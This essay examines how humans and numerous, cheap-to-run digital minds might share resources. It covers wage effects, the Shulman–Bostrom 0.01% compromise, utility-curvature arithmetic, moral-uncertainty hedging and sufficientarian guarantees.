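# How Humans and Digital Minds Could Both Live Well: Shares, Guarantees and Their Stability

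## Digital minds and why they could compete with humans for resources

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter morally for its own sake. It could be an emulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original did, or an artificial intelligence built from scratch, provided that it can be benefited or harmed. Nobody knows whether any digital minds exist today, but economists and philosophers have written about them for more than thirty years because they could be very numerous and cost very little to run, and a society that owed them what it owes to people might have little left for people. Some of these writers think the economy that digital minds would create could be so large that humans would live very well on a tiny part of it, while nearly everything else went to the minds themselves.

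The argument needs two more terms. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) define an entity as having moral status if and only if it or its interests matter morally to some degree for its own sake. On most views a dog has moral status and a car does not, since someone who smashes a car wrongs only its owner. In an earlier draft, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They meant the term to replace Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that a simple utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Efficiency here means well-being per unit of resources, so a super-beneficiary need not feel anything more intensely than a human does. A mind that lived an ordinary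 good life on a hundredth of the resources a human uses would qualify.

### Copying, running costs and speed

Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly within minutes. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) pointed out that a copied mind needs no childhood or training and can start work at once in whatever trade the original knew. A population of a thousand digital minds that doubled every month would pass eight billion in under two years. Hardware would limit this growth, but there is already a great deal of it. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Nobody has shown that such agents are minds, but the figure gives a rough idea of how many digital minds the same hardware might run. Copying also makes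 minds easy to replace. A firm could delete an outdated mind and load the newest version onto the same machine, so the digital population might consist largely of short-lived minds, each with a claim to more time.

A human needs food, housing, medicine and transport, while a digital mind needs little beyond a processor and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each month of human life would then use as much energy as 120 months of digital life. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but the falling cost of computing makes one like this more plausible. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

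Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than a person. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed does not stretch a fixed budget in the way that low running costs do. But it does let one individual use far more resources, because a digital mind could buy a thousand years of subjective life within one calendar year, which no human can do, however rich. Hanson worked out an extreme case in which an emulated person has a body seven millimetres tall, thinks about 260 times faster than a human and has a brain that draws about 16 watts. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so the emulated person would get some 1,600 times as much subjective life from each unit of energy. His calculation assumes nanomechanical computers that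 nobody has built.

### Why wages could fall to the cost of running a machine

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) places AI in the longer history of wages. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce factor, and the population grew until each worker produced only enough to subsist. Industrialisation made labour the scarce factor, and average returns to labour rose to about twenty times subsistence. Machines that could do everything a worker does would end that scarcity, because factories could make more of them.

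Hanson's 1994 essay illustrates the mechanism with a lawyer who is an upload, his word for an emulated person, and who has no strong feelings about having more of herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living on a contract lawyer's wage, and the copy may even start out in debt for its own hardware. While the wage stays above her minimum, she has reason to agree again, and every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to push the wage down to about the lowest that any one of them accepts. The number of lawyers rises, but many of the other lawyers lose their work, and a large share of those still practising are copies of one woman. Hanson later told the technology site Gizmodo that the wage would then consist of the cost of renting and running the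 hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever premium it takes to get two good candidates to compete. With many copies, the training cost per copy falls almost to zero.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the argument general. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a technology that can stand in for human workers in every task. He starts from a standard production function with land added:

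Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital and W land, which is in fixed supply. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ. Suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, which are only illustrative values, and that digital workers multiply the labour supply by a thousand.

- If factories, roads and other capital stay as they are, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level.
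- If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls to about 50%, because land has not grown.
- If technology doubles A in the meantime, the second loss disappears.

The effect on human wages therefore depends heavily on timing. Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives, because digital researchers would speed up innovation. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a simple growth model in which machines first raise human wages by complementing human work and later lower them by replacing it. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run, when innovation approaches physical limits and land and energy are still fixed. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so such growth must eventually stop.

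Digital minds could lower the floor on wages. In an economy of humans alone, wages below subsistence starve workers until labour becomes scarce, which pushes wages back up. If machines can do the same work, the supply of labour holds up as long as wages cover a machine's energy and hardware, which may cost far less than what a human needs to survive. By his own guess, Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

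Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Barnett accepts that humans would still find something to do, but he argues that the principle sets no lower limit on wages, so a job might not pay enough to buy food. A better objection is that full replacement may never come. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat human work as a collection of tasks of differing complexity, which machines master from the simplest upwards. If there are enough ever harder tasks, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. They add that a society could reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and that enough of these "nostalgic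 jobs" would hold wages up even after machines could do every task.

Forecasters also don't expect wages to collapse soon. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the wage for cognitive work is 11.5% lower.

People who own land or shares could live through a wage collapse in comfort, but everyone else would depend on transfers. Suppose a world fund pays eight billion humans $10,000 a year each, at a cost of $80 trillion. If 800 billion digital minds join with an equal claim, the same fund pays each recipient $99 a year, or 27 cents a day. Shulman and Bostrom note that giving the money to whoever would benefit most would be worse for humans, because the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Digital minds would also hold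 nearly all the votes on how to divide the fund, unless the law limited copying or counted votes differently. The equal payment falls to $99 however cheaply digital minds live and however much they enjoy life, so the rules for sharing matter even to someone who doubts that super-beneficiaries are possible.

### What the evidence says about digital minds

Nobody has shown that any present system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a September review, finds that experts fundamentally disagree about current systems and about what consciousness depends on. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an early attempt to turn the evidence into probabilities. The results strongly favour consciousness in chickens and very strongly favour it in humans, but the evidence supports consciousness in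 language models only on some views of what consciousness is. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an argument that current language agents may already be conscious if global workspace theory is right. That theory ties consciousness to the sharing of information among a mind's specialised parts. Few people in the field seem persuaded. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers polled participants recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025, and *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) summarises the results. Of the 247 respondents, 6% said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. The question had no "don't know" option.

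The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), for which Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than many writers do, as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only minds that could fare about as well or as badly as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. The median probability that one will exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

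Respondents' estimates varied widely around these medians. For 2040, the AI specialists and the digital-minds researchers both gave about even odds, the philosophers and other academics 35%, and the seven forecasters 15%. Respondents disagreed even more about how fast the population would grow. They had to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 and is a machine-learning system, and estimate how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of a given number of humans.

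| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

A few very slow forecasts pull the means up. Respondents also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median rating for total digital welfare ten years on was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Optimists thought that designers could build minds to be happy, or that the minds could modify themselves. Pessimists expected owners to treat them as tools and feared that they would suffer in training. Most respondents doubted that individuals with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would account for much of the total, and the median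 estimate of their share was 7.5%. Since the median forecast still has digital minds matching the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, most of that capacity would have to come from there being many minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already take digital minds seriously, and most respondents reported ties to communities that do. Still, a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and others gives their dates some support. The median estimate of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 was 25% among 582 AI researchers and 30% among 838 members of the US public. That survey did not require the AI to have human-level welfare, though, so the two surveys agree only roughly.

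Population estimates are even less certain. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems that display traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they feel anything, and calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. It is also unclear what counts as one mind. If each conversation is a separate subject, as David Chalmers has suggested it may be, one popular model could amount to millions of minds.

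### From falling wages to a shared world

In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicted that uploads would lower wages but should raise total wealth, so he advised people to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, and not to try to delay or segregate them. A later post on Econlib, an economics site, quotes him as expecting that the small fraction of future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living while most other minds live near subsistence. By contrast, Shulman and Bostrom looked for an outcome that is very good for both digital minds and humans. As a compromise policy, they proposed that super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They thought such a future was easy enough to describe, but that it would be harder to find an arrangement under which neither side later tramples the other.

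An arrangement that leaves both humans and digital minds well off, and keeps them so, needs a set human share and a reason for humans to have it when digital minds could get more value from it. Humans might hold their share as wealth, territory or a right to support, and each form needs some protection against digital minds that are more numerous and more capable than they are. The protection has to last through rapid growth and many generations of digital minds, whose aims may change from one generation to the next. The people living under the arrangement, perhaps one in many thousands of all minds, would also need to find it a good life.

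## Why a very small share could leave humans rich

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving humans all resources, giving super-beneficiaries all resources, and a compromise that leaves humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being regardless of who has it, would most like super-beneficiaries to get everything, but would find the compromise about 99.99% as good. An ordinary human would most like humans to get everything, but could still find the compromise "90+%" as desirable.

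The 99.99% figure follows from simple arithmetic if total well-being rises in proportion to the resources super-beneficiaries receive. Shulman and Bostrom support the 90+% figure only by pointing to the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would create. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the firm Arb Research, objects that a huge economy does not by itself make a ten-thousandth of it nearly as good as the whole. The critic guesses that the missing premise is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of wealth does less for someone who already has a lot. That guess seems right, but whether diminishing marginal utility is enough to reach 90% depends on how fast the benefit falls and how large the economy becomes.

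### A ten-thousandth of the Sun

NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* puts the Sun's output at 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives a figure less than 1% higher. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the Sun's output is about 19 trillion times present human use.

A 0.01% share of the sun's output would be about 3.8 × 10²² watts. Eight billion people dividing it equally would get 4.8 × 10¹² watts each, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses today. The average person now uses about 2,500 watts, so each would have nearly two billion times as much.

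Humans would have to use most of this energy in habitats, factories and computers elsewhere in space. Their share would be some 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and releasing that much heat here would make the ground about as hot as the surface of the Sun. Nobody has built collectors that could capture even a small part of the Sun's output, and energy is only one ingredient of wealth. But even if waste and bad planning destroyed 99.9% of the human share, the rest would give each person almost two million times the energy an average person uses now.

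### How fast the benefit of wealth falls

Let G be the number of times that total resources grow from today's level. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Growth to the full output of the Sun is about 44 doublings. Holding only a ten-thousandth of the result costs humans about 13 of them and leaves 31, and 31/44 is 0.70. If today's level counts as zero, the general formula is:

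value of the compromise to humans ÷ value of having everything = ln(G/10,000) / ln G = 1 − 9.21/ln G

So with logarithmic utility and solar-scale growth, the compromise is 70% as good for humans as having everything, which is well short of 90%. The ratio rises slowly with growth, reaching 0.89 at G = 10³⁵ and 0.90 only at G = 10⁴⁰. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. If each held a hundred billion stars like the Sun, their combined output would be about 4 × 10³⁴ times present human energy use. To get to 90%, people would need all of that energy and about 250,000 times as much benefit from each unit of it as they get today.

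A ratio of 0.70 means that someone with this utility function would be indifferent between the compromise for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance that humans get everything and a 30% chance that life stays as it is now. If zero well-being is set at a hundredth of today's consumption instead, the ratio rises slightly, to 0.74.

The shape of the utility function matters much more. Economists describe it with a number, η (eta). When consumption is c times today's level, an extra dollar is worth c^−η as much as it is today. If η = 0, an extra dollar is always worth the same, so utility is linear. Utility is logarithmic if η = 1, and if η = 2 it is 1 − 1/c, which gets closer to 1 as c grows but never reaches it.

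| η | Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | Ratio when G = 1.9 × 10¹³ | Ratio when G = 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | unchanged | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | falls by 46% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | falls by 50% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | falls by 53% | 0.93 | almost 1 |
| 2 (levels off) | falls by 75% | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The 90+% figure therefore holds if the benefit of extra wealth falls slightly faster than under logarithmic utility, but fails badly if it falls slightly more slowly. Raising η from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the ratio from 0.37 to 0.93. Nobody can measure η that finely even for people alive today, let alone for people a billion times richer.

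The bargain suits people whose wants level off. If η is 2, being ten times as rich as today brings 90% of the benefit that any increase in wealth could bring. Someone who mainly wants good health, a long life, a home and time with friends is probably like this. If wealth grew a hundred thousandfold, a ten-thousandth share would make them ten times as rich as today, and the bargain would be 90% as good for them as having everything. People with logarithmic wants would gain enormously compared with today, but would have reason to hold out for more. People with linear wants would get a ten-thousandth of what they could have had.

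### People who want galaxies

Some people may have linear wants, and wealth may bring them out. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. But he also suspected that advanced technology would offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, above all longer subjective lives and greater mental powers, and he thought it "by no means clear" that their benefits must fall off sharply. This doubt is in tension with the 90+% figure from 2020, though the Arb critique notes that the two do not strictly contradict each other, since both claims are tentative.

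Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives more examples. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or might want galaxies "like collector's items". Others might want more than their rivals have, which a general increase in wealth cannot give everyone. The essay also offers some evidence from today's billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that yield. This suggests that very rich people still have uses for their money besides giving it away. It is weaker evidence that the money still makes them happier, because they keep much of it invested and never consume it.

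One reply is that 0.01% would be enough for some very large ambitions. At 20 watts a mind, roughly what a human brain uses, one person's 4.8 × 10¹² watts would run 240 billion digital copies of that person. Someone who wants as many copies as possible would still prefer ten thousand times more. But even a person with purely linear wants, for whom twice the resources is twice as good, should accept 0.01% whenever the chance that humans would otherwise get everything is below one in ten thousand.

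Dividing resources by location may help even more. In Forethought's example, most people hold common-sense values and turn the Milky Way into a good society of a familiar kind, while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get very nearly the best future they can imagine, although the Milky Way is only one galaxy in 20 billion. Bostrom and Shulman observe that total utilitarians are not impatient and do not care where well-being occurs, so their portion could lie mostly in faraway galaxies in the distant future. Humans could then keep everything nearby and still hold far less than 0.01% of the total. This works less well for digital minds that already exist, because they need hardware and power nearby and may not want to wait.

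Location does not help people who care about what happens in the other galaxies. A comment in the online forum thread *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view. On this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what people now care about, even if those successors reflected deeply and did nothing that humans would find offensive. Someone with this view gets value only from the human part of the future, and may want that part to be as large as possible. The comment contrasts this with the idea that a great future must differ radically from humanity today. The compromise policy would fit that idea better, because it gives most of the universe to new kinds of mind.

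### What a maximiser gives up

A total utilitarian could object that even 0.01% of the Sun's output would support a vast number of digital minds. At 20 watts each, the human share would run about 2 × 10²¹ of them. Bostrom's figures give a similar answer. He took 10⁴² operations per second as the computing power obtainable from one star and 10¹⁷ as that of a human brain, which makes 10²⁵ minds per star and 10²¹ on a ten-thousandth of it. Using the larger figure, the compromise forgoes about 240 billion digital lives for every human now alive. If each of those lives matters as much as a human one, it is hard to see why the small percentage should be reassuring.

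How much this should trouble someone depends partly on whether those minds exist yet. On a person-affecting view, which says that morality concerns the people who exist or will exist anyway, nobody loses when a possible mind is never created. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reasoning no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist. If their population has grown to use all the available power, setting aside 0.01% for humans means switching some of them off or slowing them down. So the human share is much easier to defend if humans set it aside before the population of digital minds grows that large.

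A maximiser also has a reason to leave humans the 0.01% even if they have no special claim to it. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 1% chance of a conflict in which the digital minds lose everything. Avoiding that conflict would be worth 1% of the future, a hundred times the human share. Bostrom's 2003 paper applies the same reasoning to extinction, arguing that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. The argument weakens as the danger shrinks, and if humans had no means of preventing or spoiling a digital future, it would give a maximiser no reason to leave them anything. Whether the stronger side would then honour a bargain is a separate problem.

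A total utilitarian may have more to lose over how digital minds use their 99.99% than over the 0.01% that goes to humans. According to Forethought, the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost all the others. If so, a total utilitarian does far better by giving humans 0.01% and having the rest put to its best use than by winning 100% for minds that are only moderately happy. How the resources are used also matters for suffering. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if humans lose something as a result, because humans can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives and people with very different values all want to avoid such lives.

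### Hedging against moral error

The compromise also appeals to someone who does not know which view is right. Shulman and Bostrom find it attractive to make the compromise more likely and the two extreme policies less likely, whether as a hedge against moral error, out of respect for the variety of moral views, for game-theoretic reasons or as realpolitik. Hedging is a reason to compromise even for someone who could impose any policy she liked. If she is wrong, giving everything to super-beneficiaries destroys humanity for nothing, and giving everything to humans loses nearly all the value the future could have had.

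Whether hedging leads to the compromise depends on how she compares the views. The most direct method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. She multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results. Suppose she measures value in lives. Bostrom's figures allow 10²⁵ digital minds around a star, while he supposes that about 10¹⁰ biological humans could live there. Choosing the compromise over giving super-beneficiaries everything loses 10²¹ lives by the utilitarian count and saves at most 10¹⁰ by the human-centred count. She should then choose the compromise only if she thinks utilitarianism has less than about a one in a hundred billion chance of being true.

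A theory that she thinks is almost certainly false would then determine what she should do, because the stakes would be so high if it were true. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method inherits it from expected value theory.

She could instead put the views on a common scale, on which each gives 1 to its favourite policy and 0 to its least favourite. Suppose that the human-centred view scores the compromise at 0.70, as logarithmic utility would suggest, and that p is the probability she gives to total utilitarianism. The three policies then score:

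- everything to humans: 1 − p
- everything to super-beneficiaries: p
- the compromise: 0.9999p + 0.70(1 − p)

The compromise scores highest if p is between about 23% and 99.99%. If human wants level off, it scores highest at almost any value of p. If they are linear, it never scores highest, because its score is then a weighted average of the scores of the two extremes.

So the case for hedging depends on a rule that stops any one theory from dominating through numbers alone. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that different ways of handling moral uncertainty give different answers. Under one, people might have to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if they think this is probably not the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that people should set aside at least something for existing humans, even if they think it would probably be better not to. A utilitarian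 could fairly reply that a common scale is an arbitrary way of ignoring 10²¹ lives. But the method that counts those lives would also require her to follow any theory, however unlikely, on which the stakes are even higher, and few people are willing to accept that.

### Three minimum levels

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman ask what is the least humanity should get if things go well. They suggest three levels, and call the cases for them "plausible but decreasingly strong".

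**A fantastically good life for everybody** includes the option of developing into something more than human. This level sets no percentage, so the share needed depends on what such a life requires. If each life took a thousand times the energy that an average person uses today, eight billion people would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output. The 0.01% share would cover that almost two million times over.

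One proposal is to give each person a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to it. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of the compromise share. If there are 20 billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, every person would get two million stars. The combined share grows with the number of people and would reach 0.01% at a hundred billion. Bostrom and Shulman also think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, since one could carry out dead people's wishes or promote their values. Somewhat more than a hundred billion people have ever lived, so giving each of them a quadrillionth too would take about 0.01% in all.

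Present humanity could control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, with ownership spread widely. This is a thousand times the compromise share of 0.01%, and a total utilitarian would lose a tenth of the possible value. Assuming solar-scale growth, people with logarithmic wants would get 92% of what they would get from having everything, so for them the 90+% figure fits a 10% share much better than a 0.01% share. A 10% share would also give humans a real say in what fills the universe, which should matter to anyone who holds the "humanity forever" view.

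The compromise policy therefore meets the two levels that Bostrom and Shulman consider best supported, but provides a thousandth of the most generous one.

### Choosing a percentage, and when to apply it

Shulman and Bostrom give no derivation of the 0.01%, and it seems they picked the number to show how little humans might need. A standard way to derive a split is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose that without a deal humans stay at today's level and digital minds get nothing, that digital minds value resources linearly, and that the prize is the output of the Sun. The human share then comes out as follows:

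- 50% if human wants are linear
- 3.5% if they are logarithmic
- about 0.00002% if they level off as 1 − 1/c

The results differ by a factor of about two million, and 0.01% lies between the last two. People who are easily satisfied get the smallest share because they gain almost nothing by holding out for more. Humans would get less in each case if digital minds could do well without a deal. The formula reflects bargaining power as well as need, so someone who thinks the human share should be based on fairness has no reason to accept its result. But the calculation shows that no single percentage follows from the idea of a compromise.

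An early bargain could also leave both sides content with a much smaller human share than a later one. Forethought considers people who have some wants that are quickly satisfied and others that grow without limit. If they bargain while they are still fairly poor, they may get most of what they want from a small amount of resources. Once they are very rich, only the unlimited wants are left unmet, and these take a lot of resources to satisfy.

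However, an early agreement must allow for the possibility that the growth never happens. The world economy now produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is $10 billion, or $1.25 per person. The compromise would leave humans poorer than they are today unless total resources grew at least ten thousandfold. That would take about 310 years at 3% growth a year, 35 years at 30%, and 13 years if the economy doubled every year.

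Shulman and Bostrom can reply that they meant the policy for a world that already has astronomical wealth. The period before that still needs a rule. A simple one would let humans keep at least the amount of resources they have today, so that their percentage falls only as the total grows. Their minimum share would be 100% now, 1% when the economy is a hundred times larger, and 0.01% when it is ten thousand times larger. If growth stopped at a hundredfold, humans would keep 1% and digital minds would have the other 99%.

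## Guaranteeing humans enough instead of an equal share

Letting humans keep what they have today would give them a minimum but would not explain why they are entitled to one. Equal payments from a public fund would not secure a minimum for long, since they shrink as digital minds join. A world fund of $160 trillion a year that pays eight billion people $20,000 each would pay only $159 each once a trillion digital minds also qualified. To restore $20,000 for everyone, the fund would have to grow to about $20 quadrillion, or 200 times present world output, and further copying would shrink the payment again. Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable".

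The same $159 is also worth far more to a digital mind. If, to use invented figures, a good enough human life costs $10,000 a year and an equally good digital life costs $10, the payment covers about six days for a human and sixteen years for a digital mind.

Sharing by equal benefit would be even harsher on humans, since $10 buys a digital mind a year of good life and a human about nine hours. Humans would get nothing until the digital minds had all the life they could use.

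### What it means to have enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice is mainly about everyone having enough, rather than everyone having the same. The modern debate began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes the essay's central claim that inequality is "of no moral consequence" once everyone has enough. For Frankfurt, a person has enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung 2016) stresses that this standard involves no comparison with others and may differ from person to person.

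Contentment has a weakness as a standard for digital minds, because their designers could choose what satisfies them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind would be content even if it received nothing, so a designer could escape every duty to digital minds by building them that way. Another designer could build minds that are never content, however much they received. Frankfurt's word "reasonably" may rule out both cases, but then somebody has to work out what it is reasonable for a mind unlike any human to accept.

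In 2007 Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians usually make together. In the summary of her article in Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), the positive thesis stresses the importance of living above some threshold, and the negative thesis denies that certain further distributive requirements matter. Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Liam Shields later offered a weaker alternative to the negative thesis, the shift thesis, which holds that once people have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change but need not disappear.

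If a human lives just below the threshold and a super-beneficiary lives far above it, the positive thesis gives her a special claim until she reaches the threshold. Once she does, under the negative thesis she has no complaint, even if the super-beneficiary has a million times as much. Under the shift thesis she could still have a weaker claim, perhaps to part of later growth.

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) tries to explain why a threshold should matter. In his Beverly Hills case, ten rich people have a welfare level of 80 and ten thousand super-rich people have a level of 90. A gift of fine wine would raise either group by two. Crisp sees no reason to favour the merely rich just because they are worse off, and he thinks this would be so even if the groups were the same size. He concludes that priority for the worse off must stop somewhere, and he places that point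 where an impartial and compassionate observer, imagining herself in each person's position, would stop feeling compassion.

Crisp's Compassion Principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for those below the threshold of having enough. Among them, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger it is. Nobody above the threshold has priority, and Crisp mentions maximising total welfare as one plausible rule there.

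A healthy, comfortable human beside a super-beneficiary is in much the same position as the merely rich in Beverly Hills. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) recognizes that the case threatens equality as well as priority, and tries to answer it. *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) replies that Temkin treats the case as a possible state of our world, when it was meant to isolate the relevant factors. But a shared world of humans and digital minds would be real, and a large gap in wealth there would probably bring a large gap in power, which Crisp's example leaves out.

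### Seven ways to divide one fund

The rival principles lead to very different divisions of the same fund. Suppose the $160 trillion goes to eight billion humans and a trillion digital minds, well-being rises in proportion to money, and a digital mind gains a thousand times as much well-being from each dollar as a human does. An egalitarian wants everyone's well-being to be equal. A prioritarian thinks that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She can express this by applying a function that flattens as well-being rises to each individual's well-being, w, and maximizing the sum of the results.

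| Rule | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total well-being | nothing | $160 |
| Priority to the worse off, using √w | $0.16 | $160 |
| Priority to the worse off, using ln w | $159 | $159 |
| Priority to the worse off, using −1/w | $4,040 | $128 |
| Equal money | $159 | $159 |
| Equal well-being | $17,800 | $17.80 |
| Enough for everyone, then largest total | $10,000 | $80 |

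The prioritarian's answer depends on how quickly her curve flattens. She moves money around until the last dollar adds the same value on both sides. With the square root, each human ends up with a thousandth of what each digital mind has. With the logarithm, efficiency cancels out and everyone gets the same payment. Humans get more than that only if the curve flattens even faster, and even with the one in the table they get less than half of what they need. So a general concern for the worse off does not guarantee humans enough.

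Equal well-being is the best rule for humans here. It gives them 89% of the money, though they are less than 1% of the population, because it costs so much more to make them well off. Each digital mind gets less than twice what it needs for a good enough life, while the whole fund could have given it sixteen times what it needs. The levelling-down objection is that an egalitarian would see something good in making the digital minds worse off even if humans could not be raised any further. In Crisp's version, someone who cares only about equality must prefer a world where everyone is at 9 to one where half the people are at 99 and half are at 100. Crisp thinks the idea of fairness behind that preference may have grown out of envy. An egalitarian can reply that no human chose to be born with expensive needs, so a human's complaint is about bad luck rather than envy.

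Guaranteeing every human enough takes half of this fund because the fund is small. If the fund were ten thousand times larger, the same guarantee would cost 0.005% of it, half of what the compromise policy allows.

In that richer world each human would still get $10,000, while each digital mind would get about $1.6 million. The rule for money above the floor now matters a great deal. If the rule is to maximise total well-being, humans would never get more than the floor, because the reasoning that gives all new wealth to digital minds would also justify taking any wealth that humans hold above it. The shift thesis allows other rules. If everyone shared the surplus equally once all had enough, each human would also end up with about $1.6 million, and humans together would hold 0.8% of the fund. Crisp leaves the choice open, since compassion for those below the line doesn't determine how to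 distribute money above it. Casal's conclusion is strongest here, because a theory with no further principle gives no reason to help the humans who are stuck at $10,000.

### How strong the priority must be

Timmer distinguishes lexical priority, which holds whatever the size of the benefits or the number of beneficiaries, from weighted priority, which other considerations can outweigh. Crisp accepts lexical priority and its implication that, if the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 comes before raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, argues that lexical priority demands more than justice allows because it gives too little weight to the size of benefits, the number of people who gain, responsibility and desert, and distribution above the threshold. He suggests that sufficientarians balance sufficiency against other goals.

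Balancing would be dangerous for humans who live beside super-beneficiaries. In the example, a dollar does a thousand times as much for a digital mind, so humans lose the money unless well-being below the line counts more than a thousand times as much as well-being above it. If engineers build minds ten times more efficient, the weight must exceed ten thousand. For any finite weight a society chooses, a sufficiently efficient mind would have the stronger claim to the money.

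*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a softer doctrine in which the extra weight falls smoothly to zero as a person nears the threshold. This removes the sudden jump at the threshold, which many people find arbitrary. But humans competing with super-beneficiaries would never reach the threshold, because transfers to them would stop once the weight on their well-being dropped to a thousand, which happens somewhere below it.

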